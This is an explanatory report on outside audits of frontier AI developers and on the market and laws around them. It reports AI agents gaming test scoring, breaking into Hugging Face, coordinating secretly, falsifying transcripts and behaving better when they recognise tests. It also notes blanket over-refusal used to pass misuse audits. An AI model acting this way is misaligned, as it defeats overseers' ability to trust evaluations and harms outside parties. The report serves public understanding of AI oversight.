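METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it disagreed about the tests behind that judgement. METR thought the model might have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Auditors who must reach a conclusion before a release don't have that kind of evidence.

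In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models, based partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

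METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts Anthropic's conclusion but finds that the report does not adequately support it, even with the revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make and had reviewed. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

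METR therefore qualified both of Anthropic's claims. These qualifications should matter to an insurer who expects to rely on Anthropic's judgement of its next model, because Anthropic reached a plausible answer about Opus 4.6 with weak evidence, and its next answer may be less plausible. A customer who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous might ignore them.

OpenAI says outside reviewers also changed one of its tests. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company prepared to release gpt-oss, a model with open weights. Since anyone could retrain the model after release, OpenAI retrained it first to see how much it could help someone plan a biological or cyber attack. It asked outsiders to check the methods and results because few organisations had the resources to repeat the experiments.

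The review took several weeks. In response, OpenAI changed its retraining process, published a record of the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is more useful than an acknowledgment in a system card because readers can see what the reviewers recommended and judge OpenAI's reasons for rejecting some of it.

### One assessment of four developers

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR made its own assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape the companies' control, rather than starting from a developer's document. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Its main conclusion was that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not hide a large one from an active investigation. This qualifies any claim that these companies have their internal agents fully under control.

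METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's summary. Any company could have changed its practices after reading its private report, but outsiders cannot trace such changes. One small visible effect is that OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the spring exercise's questionnaire when METR evaluated Sol in June, so METR did not have to start over.

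METR also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour in the report. After a much larger incident in July, METR urged AI companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations, The Decoder reported.

### What outsiders added to the Hugging Face story

That larger incident was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out most of it between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that it was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents the next day.

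OpenAI had started these agents itself, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment, but they acted at scale without the company's knowledge. OpenAI discovered what they had done soon after it began to look. This fits METR's conclusion from the spring fairly well. It also shows that knowing an investigation would succeed offers little reassurance if nobody has a reason to start one.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, a test made up of hacking tasks, and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. It then brought in the three outside investigators, who used about $400,000 in free credits to run its models.

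For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had four days added to their planned two-day stay, which let them examine much more evidence. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. They pointed out that this evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a much larger set. The final report draws on about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

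Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, so they had little need to steal them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

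This finding contradicts OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, though not its point that the agents were fixated on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' preoccupation with the scoring at length, but calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI was running its own investigation at the same time, so it might have reached the same view without help.

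Some coverage made the change to OpenAI's account sound bigger than it was. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI's first post mentioned two models but didn't say how many agents there were. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, so the investigators supplied a missing number rather than correcting a false one.

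OpenAI also decided what the outsiders could investigate. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into its own systems, its planned fixes and its handling of the affair, although the handling raised some of the most serious questions. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had seen some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. The outside investigators could not examine why, or whether the main model, which OpenAI described as a research prototype, had influenced any of the company's products.

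OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement. It limited the investigators to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to OpenAI had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response. They admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls during editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Evaluators' wish for future invitations may therefore influence what they publish even if a developer makes no threats.

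### The six cases compared

| Claim or question | Outsiders' access and time | Verdict | Control over publication | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 | Model tested in two setups, with results at launch | Qualified | ARC Prize published both scores | Leaderboard separates the setups |
| Sol is below the self-improvement threshold | Two versions of the model and its raw reasoning | Confirmed, but time horizon not measurable | OpenAI had to approve the post | None |
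| Opus 4.6 poses very low risk | Unredacted sabotage report; other non-public material; answers to questions | Qualified | METR published reviews of two versions | Revised reports |
| How dangerous gpt-oss could become after retraining | Methods and results, over several weeks | Method qualified | OpenAI published its response | Different retraining process |
| Four developers control their internal agents | Internal models and non-public information, for a one-month period | Qualified | Companies approved non-public evidence | None that outsiders can trace |
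| Agents attacked Hugging Face for test solutions | About 1,300 transcripts, with six days on site | Contradicted on motive | OpenAI could redact | Partly revised explanation |

Most of the developers' responses required little sacrifice. Anthropic could revise a risk report, and OpenAI could describe the agents' motives more accurately, without delaying a product. A finding that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold would be much harder for a developer to accept. None of these evaluators made such a finding, so the six cases are a poor guide to how a developer would treat one.

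### What current tests miss

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, as METR suspected of Opus 4.6. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, the observed rate will be:

0.20 × 2% = 0.4%

If the next model recognises 95% of tests, the observed rate falls to 0.1%, although the model is no safer in ordinary use.

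METR raised a similar concern when it evaluated Sol. The model cheated openly, which somewhat reassured METR because OpenAI had detected and reported this kind of misbehaviour. METR warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test. The figure for Sol without its production safeguards was 48%. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour could produce the same result. METR says that distinguishing these possibilities requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in ordinary pre-release testing.

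Reading a model's reasoning used to partly solve this problem. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models.

Developers might also train a model on an evaluator's test questions. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it has shared. This can expose memorised answers, but a model could still recognise an unfamiliar question as part of a test.

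Evaluators do not agree on what a good result would be for some safety claims. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models. An auditor can report that its testers failed to break a safeguard, but has no common standard for judging whether the safeguard is good enough.

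More evidence can make an audit harder. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving it none, because the auditor can't get anything done. To handle the volume, the Hugging Face investigators used AI agents as analysts. The agents ran on Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

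The records were not entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the attacking agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, and none would overturn their conclusions, but the agents' ability to edit the transcripts is still a reason for caution.

Evaluators can also make basic mistakes. Irregular, a startup that tests models' hacking abilities, misconfigured some of its evaluations. Such mistakes are more serious in a hacking test than in a quiz, because a capable model may be able to harm real systems if it is not properly isolated. Evaluators that check developers' safeguards therefore need outside review of their own.

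### Did the evaluators cause the changes?

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August 2026. Five months earlier, METR had criticised the tests behind the previous rating. Anthropic has linked the increase to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents and METR's criticism may both have contributed, but outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

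OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is just as hard to attribute to outside evaluators. The company said it would isolate its test environments better, restrict internet access further and use much more computing power for monitoring. It had good reasons to make these changes after attacking another company, whether or not outsiders investigated. It was also getting advice from the security firm CrowdStrike and working with Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood investigators did not assess the planned fixes, so their report is unlikely to have prompted most of them.

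Developers also choose which claims outsiders see. METR's May review of Anthropic covered one section of a longer report, and OpenAI set the dates and questions for the Hugging Face investigation. If developers tend to submit claims they expect to pass review, evaluators will confirm or mildly qualify most of what they review. Readers could then infer little from those results about claims that no outsider has examined.

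A count of public corrections misses private ones, which OpenAI's standard terms make hard to reveal. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator's own results from an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish them.

A developer could make it easier to tell whether an evaluator changed its claim by recording the claim before the review starts, then publishing the original claim, the evaluator's first response and the revised version together. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's reports come close to this, and METR recommends that readers start with its review of the original. This would be harder to do for an incident, because when the evaluators arrive the developer is still working out what happened.

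## Do customers, insurers and investors act on audit findings?

The corrections that evaluators have prompted so far have cost developers little, because a company can reword a report without losing a sale. Developers would take more care over their claims if errors lost them customers or investment, or raised their insurance premiums. No established estimate exists of how much any AI audit has changed a price, an insurance premium or a developer's sales, so most of the evidence is indirect.

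### Who pays when a model fails?

Customers will pay extra for a safer model if they expect it to prevent losses of their own. How much they could lose depends on the kind of failure.

| Failure | Who suffers most | Customer's reason to pay for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI agent leaks account details | The bank and its account holders | Strong |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | The person who asked | Strong, if that person knows about the risk |
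| A criminal uses a model to hack a hospital | The hospital and its patients | Weak for everyone except hospitals |
| A developer's agents escape during a test | Strangers | Almost none |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests, so no customer could have prevented the attack by choosing a different product.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a sale an externality. Suppose a severe failure costs $500 million, of which the customer bears $10 million. A new safeguard cuts the yearly chance that this customer's use of the model causes such a failure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, a reduction of 0.000009. The safeguard is then worth:

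To everyone: 0.000009 × $500 million = $4,500 a year

To the customer: 0.000009 × $10 million = $90 a year

If the safeguard costs $1,000 a year per customer, it is well worth having, but even a perfectly informed customer won't pay that much for it. An audit that proved the safeguard worked would add at most $90 to the price. This is why the audit in the earlier price example had so little effect once most of the harm fell on other people.

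### Restaurants and surgeons

Restaurant hygiene is an easier case, because the person who chooses the restaurant is also the one who may get ill. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied Los Angeles County, which began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but few diners saw the results. Cities within the county adopted the rules at different times, and some let restaurants choose whether to display the cards, which gave Jin and Leslie groups to compare.

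Jin and Leslie found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A grade and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

That last result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that a very large salmonella outbreak hit Southern California shortly before grading began. Admissions then also fell in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The original study is therefore better evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the grades than that the grades reduced illness. Scores also bunched at 90, the minimum for an A, so some of the higher scores may reflect generous inspectors.

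Published grades can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere, using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. The published rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed. After publication, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. Hospitals spent more, and sicker patients fared worse. The paper, *Is More Information Better?*, concluded that publishing the rates had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

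A simplified example shows why surgeons were tempted to turn away the sickest patients. A surgeon has 90 patients with a 2% chance of dying in surgery and 10 with a 20% chance. If the surgeon operates on all of them, 3.8% will die on average. Turning away the 10 sickest lowers the expected death rate to 2%, even though they may have needed the operation most.

AI developers could improve their audit results in similar ways. A model that refuses every question about viruses will do well on a test of biological misuse, but vaccine researchers will find it useless. A developer could also submit its best-behaved model for audit and keep a riskier one for internal use. Auditors can guard against both by measuring how often a model refuses legitimate requests and by choosing which models to examine themselves.

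### Will large customers insist on audits?

Governments and large banks can demand an independent report before they sign a contract with a frontier developer, which households don't have the bargaining power to do. The US government already does this for computer security. Under its FedRAMP programme, an accredited outside assessor normally has to check a cloud service before federal agencies can use it. The assessment covers security measures such as access controls and encryption, so an AI product could pass even if its developer had made false claims about dangerous capabilities.

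Federal rules specific to AI have required less. A December 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies that buy language models to obtain documents written by the seller, such as model cards and acceptable-use policies.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier audits when they buy AI, with particularly strong rules for health and defence. Governments have a better reason than most customers to insist on audits, because many of the people hurt by a severe failure would be their own citizens. But an official who needs a certificate to approve a purchase may not care how demanding the audit was. A rule that set a minimum assurance level would make it harder for developers to satisfy the official with an easy audit.

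Sales figures give little sign that safety problems drive customers away. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% higher than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That quarter, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but blames the quality of its models, concerns about data retention and perhaps the season. Revenue might have grown faster without the incidents, and some customers may have given the company credit for reporting them.

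### Insurers and the problem of shared flaws

An audit is worth more to an insurer when many of its customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers up to $50 million a year in losses for one business that uses an AI agent. A clean audit lowers the insurer's estimate of the chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.6%, which reduces the expected cost from $500,000 to $300,000. A $200,000 discount would not cover the $1.8 million audit in the earlier example. But if 100 insured businesses use the same model, a single audit would save a total of $20 million.

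Those 100 policies also expose the insurer to a much larger loss. Insurers rely on most claims being independent, as house fires in different cities are. If one flaw in the model hits every business at once, the insurer could owe $5 billion in a single year. A good audit makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, and if the insurer relied on the same audit for every policy, an error in that audit could affect all 100.

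Some insurers would rather not cover AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Such exclusions would remove the insurers' reason to pay for audits.

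Brundage and colleagues ask governments to approve or reject such requests quickly. They also want governments that buy from frontier developers to require insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. Each developer would then need to convince at least one insurer that its safeguards work.

The AI Underwriting Company is trying to build a business on that idea. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which it combines with audits and insurance. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Two of the company's staff contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues.

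AIUC-1 is a standard for agents that businesses sell or use, many of which run on another company's model. A customer-service agent could meet the standard even if the developer of the underlying model had made a false claim about biological weapons. The standard is also too new for insurance claims to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses, so for now an insurer that offers a discount for a certificate is mostly relying on its own judgement.

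### What investors learned from Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The company first had to publish a registration document, the S-1, describing the risks to its business. The risk descriptions filled 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

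Some of the statements are franker than a typical safety claim. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. An earlier version of the filing described models' awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. METR had raised the same problem in its review of Opus 4.6.

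Companies have a legal reason to disclose serious risks in their filings, because investors can sue over omissions. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages them to list everything that might go wrong, which makes it hard to tell which risks are likely. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 still plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most misaligned behaviour as an ordinary problem.

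Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold them at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set on 10 November, and they opened at $111.50. Investors already knew about many of the risks and were also weighing the company's rapid growth, so the price does not show that they ignored safety. METR's finding that Anthropic's AI development had probably sped up came out shortly before the sale, but its effect on the price cannot be separated from the effects of other events in those weeks.

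Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, researchers could look for such effects with an event study, comparing the change in its share price just after an audit report with the change in similar shares. A small effect would be hard to find. Analysts' early estimates of a share's value ranged from $92 to a two-year target of $155, according to The Tech Portal, a gap probably far larger than the price change most audit findings would cause.

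Shareholders also have limited reason to worry about the worst outcomes, because they can lose no more than they invested. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue. If a disaster cost the world $10 trillion, shareholders could lose at most 15% of that on their Anthropic shares. A pension fund with a small stake in every large company should care more, because it would bear some of the remaining loss through its other holdings.

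Public shareholders who care about audit findings can't easily force Anthropic to change. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can sell their shares or complain, but they can't outvote the co-founders or the trust.

Anthropic also warns that its business could suffer from a serious safety incident at any frontier developer. Its shareholders therefore have a reason to want OpenAI audited too, though they have no say over OpenAI. If investors punish every developer for one company's failure, each developer gains less from a good audit of its own.

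### Could short sellers expose false claims?

Short sellers can profit from exposing a company's false claims without needing its consent or a fee from it. They borrow the company's shares, sell them, publish their evidence and profit if the price falls and they can buy the shares back for less. In 2020, Hindenburg Research, which had bet against the truck maker Nikola, reported that a truck in a promotional video had been rolling down a hill, not moving under its own power. Nikola's shares fell sharply.

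Suppose a short seller spends $2 million investigating a developer's safeguards and sells $50 million of borrowed shares. Borrowing them for three months at 3% a year costs $375,000. To break even, the short seller needs the price to fall by:

($2 million + $0.375 million) / $50 million = 4.75%

If other investors are only 50% likely to believe the evidence, and the price stays the same if they don't, the price has to fall by 9.5% if they do. Evidence of harm to outsiders may not lower it that much. The shares could also rise for unrelated reasons. A gain of 34%, like Anthropic's from its offer price to its opening price, would cost this short seller about $17 million.

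Newly listed shares can be hard to borrow. Anthropic's offering covered 980 million shares, about 7% of those outstanding, and most earlier holders cannot sell theirs for up to 180 days. But the offered shares were worth more than $80 billion at the offer price, so a short seller could probably borrow $50 million worth.

Short sellers may find evidence harder to get because, like other uninvited testers, they work from outside the developer. They could expose a weak safeguard much more easily than a false claim about internal monitoring. An embedded evaluator would know more but could not honestly trade on confidential information. Short sellers also profit when the share price falls, whether or not their accusation is fair, so readers need to check their evidence too.

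None of this applies directly to OpenAI, which was still privately owned when California sued it in November. Investors can bet against Alphabet, Google's parent, but a false claim about one Gemini model would only slightly affect a company that earns so much from advertising.

### A legal price for misleading statements

The law can make a false safety claim expensive even when customers and investors ignore it. A company that expects to gain $10 million from a misleading statement will be deterred by a $100 million penalty only if it thinks it has more than a 10% chance of having to pay. Audits could increase that chance by uncovering evidence that outsiders would otherwise miss.

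The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been investigating AI companies since the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. Comparing the marketing with the internal records is much like auditing a safety claim, except that the FTC can compel the companies to answer. The FTC planned to send demands to other AI organisations. If those include evaluators, the agency may see findings that developers kept out of public reports.

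As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A first case over deceptive statements often ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company later breaks the order. The law also generally treats a claim as deceptive only if it would affect consumers' choices, which could be hard to show when the claim is about a danger that mainly threatens other people.

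California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

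The state makes two claims. The first, under California's unfair competition law, concerns business practices that include the allegedly misleading statements. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. This claim addresses the externality directly, because the state argues that businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Under this claim, the state does not need to show that any of them bought anything from OpenAI.

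California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, as California courts have sometimes done in advertising cases, a million customers would bring each defendant's penalty to $2.5 billion.

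OpenAI says California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned behaviour since the attack. But the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

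Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to its own users. In June, the Florida Attorney General accused the company of falsely assuring people that ChatGPT was safe. The state requested a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert listed the request as still under consideration. At least eight states had brought such cases by November. The alleged victims in these cases relied on the product themselves, so a court can more easily connect a misleading statement to the harm.

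OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors the same week California sued. The companies had probably negotiated most of the terms beforehand, so the lawsuit probably did not prompt the agreements, although the state's investigation may have contributed.

The threat of lawsuits could also discourage developers from commissioning audits. If an evaluator had warned OpenAI about its test environment in June, California could have used the warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to commission an audit, or to keep the report confidential. But a developer can use outside scrutiny in its defence. Pusateri included publishing independent reports in his list of what OpenAI had done since the attack.

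## Can laws create a working market for AI audits?

A lawsuit like California's can punish a developer only after something has gone wrong. A legislature can act earlier by requiring every frontier developer to buy an audit each year. New auditors could then hire staff and build tests, knowing that developers would have to buy audits. But a developer that wants an audit only because the law requires one has little reason to choose a strict auditor.

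### What a reluctant buyer chooses

Suppose a strict auditor charges $3 million and has a 30% chance of reporting a serious fault, while a lenient one charges $1 million and has a 5% chance. An adverse finding would cost the developer $20 million in repairs and lost sales. With these illustrative numbers, the expected cost of each audit is:

Strict: $3 million + 0.30 × $20 million = $9 million

Lenient: $1 million + 0.05 × $20 million = $2 million

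The developer will choose the strict auditor only if its report is worth at least $7 million more, perhaps because customers or insurers trust it more. Developers who value it that much may already buy audits voluntarily. A mandate makes the others buy audits too, and they will choose the lenient auditor if the law treats both reports as equally good.

A government can try to cancel out that $7 million advantage. If officials re-examined one audit in five and always recognised a lenient one, the penalty for leniency would have to be at least $35 million. They could instead ban lenient auditors, or choose and pay the auditors themselves, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

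### How the current rules compare

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0. Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the bill closely follows California's existing frontier AI law and New York's amended RAISE Act, neither of which requires an audit.

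California passed two more laws in September. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for approving expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The table compares these laws with the rules in New York and the EU and with the White House Accord.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | White House Accord |
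|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Auditors that apply for state approval | Anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits | Large frontier developers, much as in Illinois | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
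| What is checked | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, reports and public statements | AI risks, with methods the auditor proposes | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | No outside audit | Systemic risks and safeguards | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Who may audit | Any competent third party that the developer hires | Auditors that meet the state's criteria | Registered auditors | – | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions; experts whom the European Commission appoints | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
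| Independence | No financial interest in either direction; pay cannot depend on the result | Criteria must consider dependence on the assessed company; pay cannot depend on the result | No interest that would impair independence; no auditing one's own work; one-year gap for some former employees | – | The code asks for independent evaluators | Not defined |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Yearly report to the state on the auditor's methods | Report goes to the audited company | The developer's own documents | Reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where necessary | None required; reports go to a board committee |
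| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Loss of approval | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Dates | In force January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Signed September 2026 |

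The EU's AI Act is binding, but its provisions for outside evaluators are mainly in a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply. The code lets a developer do without an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. With few evaluators available, the second exception could matter a great deal. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer that cannot find a competent auditor will have to either break the law or hire a weak auditor.

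The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access for them. No other rule in the table lets a government send in an auditor the developer did not choose.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Whitford's *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) reported that state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors by August 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, had not become law by then. The White House Accord is voluntary and one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to meet and set standards themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line saying it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

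Trump has also created an interagency Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by the start of February 2027.

### What an Illinois audit would cover

SB 315 appears to require only a check on paperwork. The auditor has to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the law. That section requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models. A developer could write a weak framework and still comply.

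But the same section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Read literally, this means an auditor checking compliance with that section has to consider whether the developer's safety claims are true. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including help with weapons of mass destruction and models that evade control. The ban would not cover claims about smaller harms.

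What auditors examine will depend on how they and the attorney general interpret the law. Under a narrow reading, auditors would review documents, while a broader one might require them to test a model.

The independence rules would settle some of the conflicts in the current market. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, so it could not hire Goodfire as its Illinois auditor. METR's free tokens are less clearly a "financial interest" in a developer. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm, while individual auditors who own shares in the developer apparently need only disclose the conflict in the report. The law does not limit how much of a firm's income can come from one developer or stop the firm from selling that developer other services.

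The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to show others how it reached its conclusion.

Developers also make the redactions, which must protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or comply with other laws. They must describe the type of material they removed and give a reason. The state receives the redacted report too. When officials ask to see the auditor's report, the developer can still withhold the same material, so officials may struggle to tell whether a redaction was justified.

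The fines are small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue. It is also less than the $3 million fee in the example, so a developer that openly refused an audit could save money the first time. The EU's penalties are much larger. A company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion.

A developer would probably still rather comply than explain to customers and journalists why it had broken the law. But it can avoid the fine for skipping an audit by hiring either a strict auditor or a lenient one, and SB 315 sets no penalty for the auditor.

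The law may not create much business either. If it covers five developers, it guarantees five audits a year, which would support only one auditor at the fees and fixed costs in the earlier example. To support more auditors, developers would have to buy other audits too, or auditors would need other clients.

### California's register

Illinois creates demand for audits but does not screen the auditors. California plans to screen them, but under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an approved auditor in order to develop or sell AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version of the state's auditor register, describes it as preparation in case the law requires audits in future.

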